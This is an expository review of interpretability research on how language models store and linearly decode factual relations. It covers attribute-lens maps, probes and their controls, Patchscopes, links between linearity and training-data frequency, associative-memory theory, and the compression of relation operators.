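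The greater danger for factual probes is a shortcut that also works on new subjects, such as guessing a birthplace from a surname. Neither surnames nor real birthplaces predict random labels, so a probe that relies on surnames would still have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence by treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

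A control can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut still works in it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so position still predicts success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a ranking score where chance is 0.5. A similar control for birthplaces would shuffle the cities among people with the same surname.

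### Does a map built from derivatives avoid the problem?

Hernandez and colleagues contrast their method with probing because theirs avoids "the introduction of a training process entirely". The map therefore has almost no opportunity to memorise answers.

They still choose the layer and $\beta$ by search, but specifying one of 29 possible inputs (the embeddings and the 28 layers) takes less than 5 bits, while listing the capitals of 16 countries, each chosen from 24 cities, takes about 73. The search can still select a layer that happens to do well on the test subjects. Choosing the layer by edit success reduces this risk for faithfulness but does not remove it, because the two scores are correlated.

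The choice of the eight examples matters more to someone using the lens than to someone reading the published averages, because the averages cover 24 random draws and a lens uses one map from one draw. For the relation between products and their companies, mean faithfulness is 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.14 between draws, so two researchers could easily get quite different lenses.

Another problem is that $W_r$ can include facts stored in later layers, because the derivative passes through every layer after the subject state. Suppose the state at "France" identifies the country but contains nothing about Paris, and a later attention head has weights that turn "France" into "Paris". The map would include this step and return "Paris". Geva and colleagues found such heads in GPT-J. Held-out probes don't have this problem because they don't use the later weights. If a probe correctly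 predicts the capital of a country outside its training data, the state must contain the capital or something correlated with it.

A Jacobian map is better evidence about how the model computes the answer, while a well-controlled probe is better evidence about what the hidden state contains. The name "attribute lens" can obscure this difference by suggesting that the attribute was already in the state.

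### Letting the rest of the model do the reading

An experimenter can keep the later layers, instead of replacing them with a matrix, and change the text around the hidden state. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on a sentence that mentions, say, the United States, and copy the hidden state at "States". They then run a second prompt, "The largest city in x", replace the hidden state at "x" with the copy, and let the model continue. The second prompt never names the country, so if the model writes "New York City", it must have used the copied state.

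This method needs no training and can return a phrase of any length. It also includes the attribute lens as a special case, in which the copied state passes through an affine map and goes directly to the last layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the full version on GPT-J with 12 of the 2023 relations, taking the subjects from Wikipedia sentences, and compared it with a logistic regression probe. The last column below adds the faithfulness of the 2023 maps:

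| Relation | Trained probe | Patchscope | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% | 6% |
| Task to tool | 10.1% | 48.1% | 29% |
| Country to currency | 17.7% | 51.0% | 58% |
| Object to category | 65.6% | 54.8% | 85% |
| Athlete to sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | 76% |
| Star to constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% | 41% |

The columns use different scoring rules. The first two average over all the layers a state can come from, while the affine map uses one chosen layer. A Patchscope answer counts as correct if the object appears in the next 20 tokens for any layer where the experimenters could insert the state. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the Patchscope gets about 28 attempts, while the probe gets one.

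The probe's low score for chief executives, 5%, is also almost inevitable, because it can choose only among people in its training data and nearly every company in the dataset has its own chief executive. As with the eight-example regression, this failure doesn't show that the information is missing or nonlinear.

The Patchscope's 47.8% is more informative because, even with generous scoring, GPT-J couldn't name so many chief executives unless the copied state identified the company. The company's hidden state therefore contains what the model needs, and the affine map must fail for another reason. But the state may not contain the chief executive's name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information. If a state from layer 10 enters the second run at layer 1, it goes through the early MLPs again, which could retrieve the fact then. The same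 objection applies to the later weights inside $W_r$, but a Patchscope gives the model more opportunity to retrieve the fact.

A Patchscope copies only the hidden state of the last token in a star's name, so the low score for stars fits the earlier suggestion that GPT-J relies partly on the name's other tokens to identify the constellation.

Patchscopes can also show at which layer a model identifies a subject, which helps interpret the early layers of an attribute-lens grid. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" and prompted it to describe the subject from the hidden state at the last token. With states from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from layer 4 it described a royal title, and only with the state from layer 6 did it describe Diana. A lens used to read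 her birthplace at layer 2 would therefore be applied to a state that mostly represents Wales.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not state

Patchscopes and the distraction experiment use facts that the model can produce under ordinary conditions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that the model doesn't produce. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the true answer if it hadn't come up.

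They measure knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. If the internal $K$ is higher than every external $K$, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

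In one example, they asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ was 8 out of 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The best external score ranked 5 of the 8 pairs correctly.

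The probe outperformed every external score for every combination of model and relation. Its average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though none of the 1,000 samples contained it.

The probe's training makes some simple explanations unlikely. Gekhman and colleagues trained it mostly on questions that the model answers correctly, using the model's own answer as the correct example and a sampled error as the incorrect one. The probe therefore couldn't learn how the dataset words its answers, and a preference for answers that the model tends to generate would have counted against an answer the model never generated. Luck is harder to rule out for the 9%, because the odds depend on the number of distinct wrong answers. With four wrong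 answers, as in the Volvo example, a random ranking would put a single added true answer first a fifth of the time.

This is evidence that a probe can recover something about the fact, but it tests only recognition. The probe receives a hidden state computed from text that already includes "Volvo Buses", whereas the attribute lens has to produce "Princeton" from Bradley's hidden state. A model might recognise the right manufacturer in the text without having it in the hidden state for the bus. The results therefore support the view that a model can have more stored than its generated text shows, but they do not show whether an affine map could read the missing facts from the subject's hidden state.

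The probe was also of limited use for improving answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

### Reading the relation instead of the object

All these readouts start from a relation that the experimenter has chosen. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, try to identify the relation itself from the model's activity just before it writes the object. Their probe reads what each attention head $h$ adds at that position, $t$:

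$$\Delta_h(t) = W_{O,h} \sum_j \text{Attn}_h(t, j)\, V_h(j)$$

Here $V_h(j)$ is the head's transformed copy of the hidden state at token $j$, $\text{Attn}_h(t,j)$ is the weight the head gives that token, and $W_{O,h}$ is the head's output matrix. Because the head's contribution is a sum over tokens and the probe is linear, researchers can calculate how much each earlier token contributed to a prediction.

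The probe chose among five relations, with five labelled examples of each, and was right 90% to 91% of the time in four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Its accuracy fell to about 65% when it used only what the attention heads took from the subject's last token. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt mainly from words other than the subject.

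With 16 relations, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 67% and 72%. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the score for constellations was 99%, but the score for "part of" was 40%. The constellation relation can therefore be easy to detect in a model even though, as the experiments on GPT-J suggest, the constellation itself is hard to read from the star's name.

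The prompt contains the whole sentence with blanks for the names, and phrases such as "crosses the river" reveal the relation, so these scores don't measure stored facts. Popovič and Färber found that about half of the positive evidence for the probe's predictions came from characteristic words, but only 5% to 8% of its errors closely followed them. They caution that this kind of tracing explains the probe's decisions, not the model's computation.

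Popovič and Färber's probe was less precise for relations with more possible objects in Wikidata. In 2023, a similar pattern suggested that a model can't linearly encode a very large set of names, but this probe never has to name an object. They suggest that relations with many objects may be more generic and harder for the model to identify. They also found lower precision when several relations tend to link the same two entities, possibly because those relations overlap in the hidden state. Both findings are correlations over 16 relations, but they give another reason to doubt that the number of objects alone explains why some maps fail.

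## How training data and storage shape linear relations, 2025 to 2026

If the number of possible objects doesn't fully explain why some maps fail, how often each fact appears in the training data may also matter. Far more web pages mention both France and Paris than mention both a minor actor and his mother. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using three models whose training text is public.

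### Counting subjects and objects that occur together

Merullo and colleagues studied three models, GPT-J and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. The institute publishes OLMo's training text in the order it was used, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The researchers could therefore count how often a fact had appeared in the training text before a given checkpoint. They tested eight checkpoints, the earliest saved after 41 billion tokens.

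A program can't easily recognise every sentence that states a fact, so they counted co-occurrences instead. In OLMo, a co-occurrence is any training sequence (the fixed-length stretch of text a model processes at once) that contains both the subject and the object. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names, which took 900 processors about a day. For GPT-J they had only counts of whole documents containing both names. This difference probably matters little, because the two ways of counting gave almost the same numbers for the finished OLMo model.

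They fitted maps for 25 of the 26 factual relations. They left out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers are Antarctica, so a map could do well by always giving that answer. As in 2023, each map came from eight examples, but each relation now had its own scaling factor $\beta$, and the examples could include facts that the model gets wrong. Allowing those facts let them use the same examples at every checkpoint, and the maps worked just as well.

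They mainly use causality, the success rate of edits made by inverting the map, rather than faithfulness, because an early checkpoint often outputs the same token whatever the subject. A map that reproduces that token gets a high faithfulness score without using any information about the subject.

The correlation between causality and co-occurrence was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Merullo and colleagues also looked for the number of co-occurrences above which average causality exceeds 0.9:

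| Model | Average co-occurrences per fact |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

They suggest that larger models may need fewer examples of a fact, but caution that three models are too few to tell. GPT-J was trained on different text, so only the two OLMo models make a reasonably clean comparison. The thresholds aren't strict requirements, since some relations below them also have high causality.

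The thresholds held at every stage of training. Even at an early checkpoint, a relation had a good map if its facts had already appeared often enough in the training data. This counts against the idea that maps improve only because the whole model improves.

The correlation between frequency and linearity could also reflect differences between the relations themselves. At every checkpoint, countries and their languages often come up together, while people and their mothers rarely do. But there are also far fewer languages than mothers, and a language is a different kind of object from a person. Only retraining a model with different frequencies would separate these explanations. Merullo and colleagues say this was too expensive, so they don't claim that frequency causes linearity.

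The causality score also rose with accuracy when the prompt contained five completed examples, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-7B. In the finished model, the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average. The gap was much larger for stars and constellations, which had an accuracy of 84% and a causality score of 44%. A star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in the training set, so a model can evidently learn a rare fact without having a linear map that works well for it. Stars are a difficult test case, though, because the last token of a star's name often doesn't identify the star.

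### Estimating training data from the maps

Many companies release a model's weights but not its training text, so Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often a name occurs in that text from how well the maps work.

They trained a random forest that averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Its inputs were the language model's accuracy, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and several scores for the linear map, including faithfulness and causality. They always tested the forest on a relation left out of its training data, and counted a predicted frequency as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true one.

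Within OLMo-7B, the random forest predicted the object's frequency correctly about 70% of the time. Its average error was 2.1 in natural log units, or a factor of about 8, compared with 4.2, or a factor of about 67, without the map scores. The map scores helped much less in predicting co-occurrences, where the error was 1.9 with them and 2.3 without.

A more practical test is to train the forest on one model and apply it to another, as someone would have to do with a model whose data is secret:

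| Prediction | With map scores | Accuracy and probability only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in GPT-J's data | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects in OLMo's data | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrences in GPT-J's data | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences in OLMo's data | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The map scores clearly help when the forest is trained on OLMo and predicts counts in GPT-J's training data. In the other direction, they barely beat a constant guess, and for co-occurrences they don't meaningfully beat it. Individual errors can also be huge. Princess Diana appears about 27,000 times in GPT-J's data, but the forest predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. At this level of accuracy, the method might show whether a company trained its model on a lot of text about a subject, but not whether it used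 a particular document. Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions without other evidence.

### A weaker correlation in OLMo 3

In 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the frequency comparison on 28 relations with OLMo 3, a later model from the same institute. They counted documents that contain both names, however far apart, in the three collections of text used to train the model.

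| Frequency of | Merullo and colleagues, with causality | Rohweder and colleagues, with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Object | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Both together | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The figures for objects are almost the same, but those for subjects and for co-occurrence are much lower in OLMo 3. The first column gives Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points are to a straight line, and the second gives Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the relations. That difference alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

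The choice of score may explain more of it. Edits can succeed where the readout fails, as they did for cities and countries in GPT-J, so a relation may rank high on one score and low on the other. Constant answers can also raise faithfulness. Merullo and colleagues dropped the landmark relation for this reason, and it scores 0.92 in OLMo 3.

The relations also differ, because Rohweder and colleagues include three that link a first name to a gender, religion or birthplace. Two of these have a faithfulness of 0.97, but a model can learn that Giovanni is an Italian name from text about thousands of individual Italians, without any document stating it. Counting names as plain text adds more noise, because a common first name refers to many different people, and Rohweder and colleagues did not try to match alternative names for the same thing.

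OLMo 3 may also have seen most of these facts often enough that nearly all the relations are above a threshold like the one in OLMo-7B. The remaining differences in frequency would then matter less. Nobody has measured such a threshold for OLMo 3.

Object frequency has the highest correlation with faithfulness in the second study, but it may partly reflect the number of possible answers. The names of countries, languages and sports are common and few, whereas most people's parents have rare names drawn from a very long list. Rohweder and colleagues also measured the probability OLMo 3 assigns to each answer's first token after ten general-purpose openings. This probability had almost no correlation with faithfulness (−0.11), so a map doesn't seem to work better just because the answer begins with a common token.

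With so few relations, all these numbers are imprecise. By a standard approximation, a Spearman correlation of 0.46 over 28 relations has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.71, and the interval for 0.57 is from about 0.24 to 0.78, so the data can't show that object frequency matters more than co-occurrence. Even a correlation of 0.82 over 25 relations would have an interval from about 0.63 to 0.92, which overlaps slightly with the interval for co-occurrence in OLMo 3.

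These intervals also assume that the relations are independent, but many share subjects or objects. Rohweder and colleagues, who describe their results as exploratory, tried ten measures of frequency and did not adjust their p-values for the number of measures. With the strictest common adjustment, a p-value would have to be below 0.005. Object frequency (0.001) and the share of a subject's documents that also mention the object, pooled over all subjects (0.002), meet that threshold, but simple co-occurrence (0.015) does not.

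*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measures linearity for 70 relations on eleven models. With that many relations, the interval around 0.46 would shrink to roughly 0.24 to 0.63. Using eleven models doesn't narrow it much further, because relations that are easy for one model tend to be easy for others trained on similar text.

Comparing subjects within one relation avoids much of the problem, since the type of object stays the same. Rohweder and colleagues came close to such a test with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Nine were in the 2023 dataset, and the other 13 are mentioned less often in text. OLMo 3 correctly named all 22 capitals. Its map for capitals got seven of the nine right but only five of the 13, and the scores for largest cities were the same. Some of the map's errors were cities strongly connected to the country,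 such as Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and others repeated the country's name. If the 12 successes were spread at random over the 22 countries, at least seven would fall among the nine about 8% of the time, so this is only weak support for an effect of frequency.

### Facts stored in the weights

A correlation with frequency doesn't explain how training produces a linear relation. Two theoretical studies of one-layer transformers describe different ways to store facts, with different consequences for a linear readout.

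Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory. Each input $x$ has a random vector $e_x$ of length one, and each output $y$ has a random vector $u_y$. To store the rule that $x$ leads to $f(x)$, they add up one small matrix per fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top, \qquad W e_x = u_{f(x)} + \sum_{x' \neq x} (e_{x'} \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x')}$$

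Multiplying by $e_x$ returns the right output plus some interference from the other facts. Suppose France is (1, 0), Italy is (0.6, 0.8), and the vectors for Paris and Rome are at right angles. Multiplying by France's vector then gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 0.6, so Paris still scores higher even though the vectors for the two countries overlap.

Because only the highest score matters, the memory can tolerate a lot of interference. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix with $d^2$ entries can store a number of facts proportional to $d^2$, up to logarithmic factors, if every input has a different output. With orthogonal vectors, it could store only $d$ facts. An MLP's capacity is also roughly proportional to its number of parameters.

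They then define a task closer to real factual recall. A prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer. They assume that no two relations share an answer, so a city that is somebody's birthplace can't also be a capital. Their main theorem is that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can answer every question if either part has enough parameters, with the number needed roughly proportional to the number of subjects times the number of relations.

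The proof gives two ways to do this. In the first, attention stores the facts. The subject's vector retrieves all of its answers, and the relation's vector retrieves every answer that occurs with that relation. For Miles Davis and the instrument he played, the subject's list might be "trumpet" and "Alton", his birthplace, and the relation's list might be "trumpet", "guitar" and "tuba". "Trumpet" is the only word on both lists, so it gets the highest total. In the second way, attention only adds the vectors for the subject and the relation, and the MLP looks up the answer for that combination.

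To test the theorem, they trained one-layer transformers of many shapes and searched for the largest set of random facts that each could learn with 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the number of parameters. For a fixed set of 32 subjects and 32 relations, they could make the MLP smaller if they made the attention part larger, and vice versa. They also proved that no method could do much better, because the parameters must contain enough bits to specify all the facts.

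### Facts stored in the subject's vector

Nichani and colleagues keep subject vectors random in their theorems. Ravfogel and colleagues let training change these vectors, so the vector for Miles Davis can itself contain his instrument and birthplace.

Here is a small example of how this works. Give each of four answers a vector with two coordinates:

| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| Trumpet | (1, 1) |
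| Guitar | (1, −1) |
| Alton | (−1, 1) |
| London | (−1, −1) |

Davis's vector consists of his instrument followed by his birthplace, and Cat Stevens's is built in the same way:

$$s_{\text{Davis}} = (1, 1, -1, 1), \qquad s_{\text{Stevens}} = (1, -1, -1, -1)$$

One matrix reads the instrument of either man, and another reads the birthplace:

$$W_{\text{instrument}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{birthplace}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

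For Davis, the first matrix gives the vector (1, 1). The dot product of this vector is 2 with "trumpet", 0 with "guitar" and "Alton", and −2 with "London", so the answer is "trumpet". The second matrix gives (−1, 1), the vector for "Alton". In a trained model, the facts needn't occupy separate coordinates. If training mixes all four coordinates by an invertible matrix $M$, the readout changes from $W$ to $W M^{-1}$, which is still linear.

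The model must also choose the right part for each question. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, an MLP does this with a penalty that depends on the relation. The penalty is zero for the part that the question asks about and at least 2 for every other part. For each coordinate $v$ and penalty $p$, it computes

$$\max(v - p,\, 0) - \max(-v - p,\, 0)$$

With $p = 0$ this returns $v$ unchanged. With $p = 2$ it returns zero, because $v$ is always either 1 or −1. The MLP contains no facts about Davis or anyone else, and it works for any subject whose vector follows the pattern.

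They prove that vectors of $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions are enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, even if all the relations share the same answers. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions. The models in their experiments needed only 128, so the theorem shows that a compact solution exists but does not give the smallest possible dimension. Storing the facts still takes about the same total number of parameters, but most of them are now in the table of subject vectors.

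Ravfogel and colleagues compared these models with others whose subject vectors stayed fixed at random values, which could also learn all 16 relations but needed 512 dimensions. In a second experiment, they kept eight relations and increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. When training could change the vectors, the dimension needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With fixed vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP's width stayed the same, and with the square root of that number if the width grew too. Nichani and colleagues' theory predicts the results for fixed vectors, because the number of parameters must grow with the number of facts.

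In the most direct test of the selecting MLP, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced every fact with a random new one after training and kept the MLP as it was. They used the fitted readouts to calculate each subject's new vector, without further training. The old MLP got many of the new facts right. In models with fixed vectors, the same procedure gave results near chance.

A model with 48 dimensions and 16 relations, too small to store all the facts, answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave a correct fact about the right subject but for a different relation, as if it answered "Alton" when asked what Davis plays. A model with fixed vectors and similar accuracy did this in 39% of its errors. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these mistakes to a language model confusing one capital with another. The comparison doesn't fit very well, because naming Italy's capital for France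 is an error about the subject, and answers that belong to a similar subject made up only 2.7% of the 48-dimension model's errors. Giving a country's largest city as its capital would be a closer match.

### When a linear map should work

If the subject's vector contains its facts, a linear map should work well. In Ravfogel and colleagues' construction, the step from subject to answer is exactly linear once the relation is fixed. For every subject, the MLP passes on the chosen part with a slope of 1 and blocks the others with a slope of 0. The Jacobian from a single subject would therefore give the right answer for all the others without scaling, however many objects the relation has. A probe trained on enough examples would also succeed on new subjects.

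If the weights hold the facts and the subject vectors are random, a probe has to fail on new subjects, since nothing in their vectors relates to the answer. A Jacobian map might still succeed, because it includes the weights after the subject state. In the version where attention stores the facts, each head handles only some subjects. A map fitted on eight subjects would include the heads that handle them, so it could answer correctly for a new subject that one of these heads also handles, but it would miss subjects handled by other heads. In the version where the MLP looks up each combination, a derivative at one subject gives little reason to expect the right answer for another.

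We therefore can't determine which account is right from a successful Jacobian map, but we can by testing a probe on new subjects. The results in the small models match the predictions, since readouts that worked almost perfectly on trained subject vectors did no better than chance when the vectors were fixed.

In pretrained models, the evidence suggests a combination of the two. Ravfogel and colleagues scored their probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For facts about people, the average over five models was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Much of the information therefore appears only after the early layers process the name. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that those layers may look facts up in their weights and add them to the subject state, from which later layers select one. This fits Geva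 and colleagues' finding that early MLPs add information to the subject state.

No one has yet confirmed this by experiment in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether pretrained models make the errors their theory predicts. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use associative memories like theirs.

Neither theory explains the link with frequency. Nichani and colleagues show that if a memory is too small for all the facts and some facts are much more common than others, storing the most common ones comes close to the lowest possible error. This could explain why GPT-J correctly names so few people's mothers, but not why the map for capitals fails on Morocco when OLMo 3 answers correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues say their experiments leave out uneven frequencies, among other features of real facts, so a natural next step would be to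 train the same small models on some facts more often than others and see which facts a linear map can read.

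## What the fitted matrices encode: shared properties and word forms, 2025 to 2026

How often a fact occurs in the training text may help to explain which maps work, but not what a working map detects. A map fitted on landmarks and their countries could depend on something specific to where buildings stand, or on a looser association between a name and a country. In the second case, it should also work for foods and languages. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

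### Using a map on other relations

They call the test cross-evaluation. For $k$ relations it gives a $k \times k$ table of scores:

$$F_{j,l} = \text{score of the map for relation } j \text{ on the facts of relation } l$$

The diagonal of the table shows how well each map does on its own relation. If every map captured only its own relation, all the other entries would be close to zero.

Hernandez and colleagues also report "faithfulness", but they measure it differently, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. The 2023 score compares a map's answer with the model's own answer, on facts that the model gets right. Christ and colleagues compare the map's answer with the true object, so a map that reproduces one of the model's mistakes is marked wrong. When they fitted Jacobian maps to eight examples of each relation in GPT-J, the average score was 0.41 by their measure, compared with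 the 0.59 reported in 2023.

On the original 47 relations, most maps score highest on their own relation, as we'd expect because few relations in the dataset have similar meanings. But several maps score above 0.7 on another relation. Three relations link personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations to genders. The map fitted to each scores around 0.65 on all three, and the occupation map scores higher on characteristics than the characteristics map does.

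The map from a word to its first letter also works for superlatives. Christ and colleagues attribute this to spelling, because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. If the tokeniser splits "cleverest" into "clever" and "est", a map only has to return "clever" to be counted as correct. The first-letter map would then be returning that whole token, since the letter "c" alone would not match.

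To see whether such cases follow a pattern, they built a dataset of 79 relations, many of which they expected to share a property, and cut down the largest of the old ones. The results for GPT-J fall into groups:

| Expected property | Example relations | Same objects? | Do the maps transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Landmark to country, language to country | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Adjective to antonym, noun to antonym | Mostly no | Yes |
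| Identity | Chip to manufacturer, theorem to mathematician | No | Yes |
| Gender | Occupation to gender, actor to gender | Yes | Only within two separate groups |
| Age | Animal to its young, person to age at death | No | No |

Similar groups appear in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", rather than representing individual relations. The country of a capital city and the country of a dish would then be the same property of different subjects.

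### Shared content or shared answers

A map can also do well on another relation just because both relations have the same few possible answers. The gender relations have only two, "man" and "woman", so a map that always gives the more common one gets at least ten of 19 occupations right. A score of 0.65 means about twelve. Rohweder and colleagues make the same point about ordinary faithfulness scores, which can be high "by elimination" when there are few possible answers. The gender maps are therefore weak evidence for a shared property, even though they are the clearest example of transfer.

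Two relations can also share facts. In the 2023 data, at least nine of the 24 countries have a capital that isn't their largest city, so the two are the same for up to 15. A perfect map for capitals would then score up to 63% on largest cities, even if it detected only capitals. The inside and outside colours of fruits overlap in the same way. The map for each scores only about 0.3 on its own relation and about the same on the other.

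Neither explanation covers the whole table, because sharing objects is neither necessary nor sufficient for maps to transfer between relations. The objects of the antonym relations are mostly different words, and chip makers and mathematicians have nothing in common, but the maps still transfer. The gender relations all have the same two objects, but their maps form two groups, one fitted on roles, such as occupations and degrees, and the other on the names of authors, actors and athletes.

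The identity group transfers because the subject's name often contains the object. A chip's name often includes its manufacturer and a theorem's name often includes its mathematician, so one map can serve both relations by returning part of the subject. The relations share this operation, but it isn't a stored fact about chips or theorems.

The country group is the best evidence for a shared property, because it has many possible answers and its subjects range from cities to languages. A stronger test would compare each score with two baselines, the score from always giving the map's most frequent answer and the score when the map is applied to the hidden state of a different subject from the same relation. If the score stayed the same with the wrong subject, the map could not be using the subject.

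If the maps do detect properties, we should label them carefully. An attribute lens labelled "country of birth" may show the country most strongly associated with a person, which could be where they became famous. The lens would then be right for most people but wrong for emigrants. OLMo 3's map for capitals, which gave Paris for Morocco, may have made this kind of error. This explanation also fits Rohweder and colleagues' finding that the subject terms of the maps for capitals and largest cities are largely interchangeable.

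A coarse property can't fully explain the results for capitals, though. If a map used only the information that Italy is a country, or that it is in Europe, it could not produce Rome rather than Paris. The property would have to be specific enough to identify the country, and the map would still have to turn that identity into the name of a city.

### Fitting 47 matrices into one million numbers

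If the maps overlap, storing them together should take much less space. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so 47 full matrices contain $47 \times 4{,}096^2$ numbers, or about 788 million. Christ and colleagues stack the matrices into a three-way array, or tensor, with one axis for the subject, one for the output and one for the relation. They then replace the tensor with a few small arrays that produce each matrix when needed.

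In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation $R$ is

$$W_R = P_o\left(\sum_k r_k T_k\right)P_s, \qquad r = P_r v_R$$

where $v_R$ is a vector that represents the relation. The calculation for one subject goes as follows, using one of the sizes they tried.

1. $P_s$ reduces the subject state from 4,096 numbers to 100.
2. $P_r$ reduces the relation's vector from 4,096 numbers to eight, $r_1$ to $r_8$.
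3. These eight numbers are the weights in a sum of eight small matrices, $T_1$ to $T_8$, each 100 by 100.
4. The combined matrix turns the subject's 100 numbers into 100 new ones.
5. $P_o$ expands them to 4,096 numbers, which go to the decoder head.

All the relations share $P_s$, $P_o$ and the eight small matrices, and differ only in the eight weights. The parameters add up to less than a million:

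| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $P_s$ | 4,096 × 100 | 409,600 |
| $P_o$ | 4,096 × 100 | 409,600 |
| $P_r$ | 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 |
| $T_1$ to $T_8$ | 100 × 100 × 8 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 931,968 |

This is about 1/850 of the full stack. They also include an added vector by appending a constant 1 to every subject state, which requires only about a hundred more parameters.

Christ and colleagues keep the language model fixed and train the small arrays to give a high probability to the first token of the true object, instead of compressing Jacobians to get them. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 0.41 with 788 million parameters. They also outperformed low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation.

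The first comparison gives the networks an advantage because it scores them on the dataset they were trained on, whereas each Jacobian map comes from just eight examples. The network above has roughly 84 parameters for each of the about 11,000 facts in the data, and Nichani and colleagues' work suggests that this could be enough to memorise many of them. But when Christ and colleagues gave every subject and object a fixed random vector, small networks failed to learn even the training facts, so the networks' success must depend partly on structure in GPT-J's own vectors.

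The separate matrices are a fairer baseline because they have the same training objective, but they are at a disadvantage because each needs its own parameters. A matrix of rank $k$ needs $2 \times 4{,}096 \times k$ parameters, so 47 matrices need 770,048 at rank two and over a million at rank three. With 770,048 parameters in total, each separate map can vary its output along only two directions, while the shared design allows up to 100. The networks' advantage therefore shows that many relations can use the same 100 input and output directions. It doesn't show that the relations have similar meanings. Christ and colleagues point out that the compression works on the original dataset, where few relations do.

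Another variant first passed the relation's vector through a small nonlinear network. It did consistently worse, so a weighted sum seems to be enough to describe how the relations combine.

### New subjects and new relations

Results are weaker on facts outside the training data. Christ and colleagues trained the network on three quarters of the facts and tested it on the rest. Its average score on the 79 relations was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common object. The network beat that guess on 49 relations, tied on eight and did worse on 22. On the original 47 relations, it matched or beat the guess on 34.

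Small samples make the scores for single relations unreliable. The relation for mixing colours with blue has only six facts, which leaves one or two for testing. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes beat guessing by a much wider margin on T-REx, but they used a separate map for each relation and were tested only on facts the model knew.

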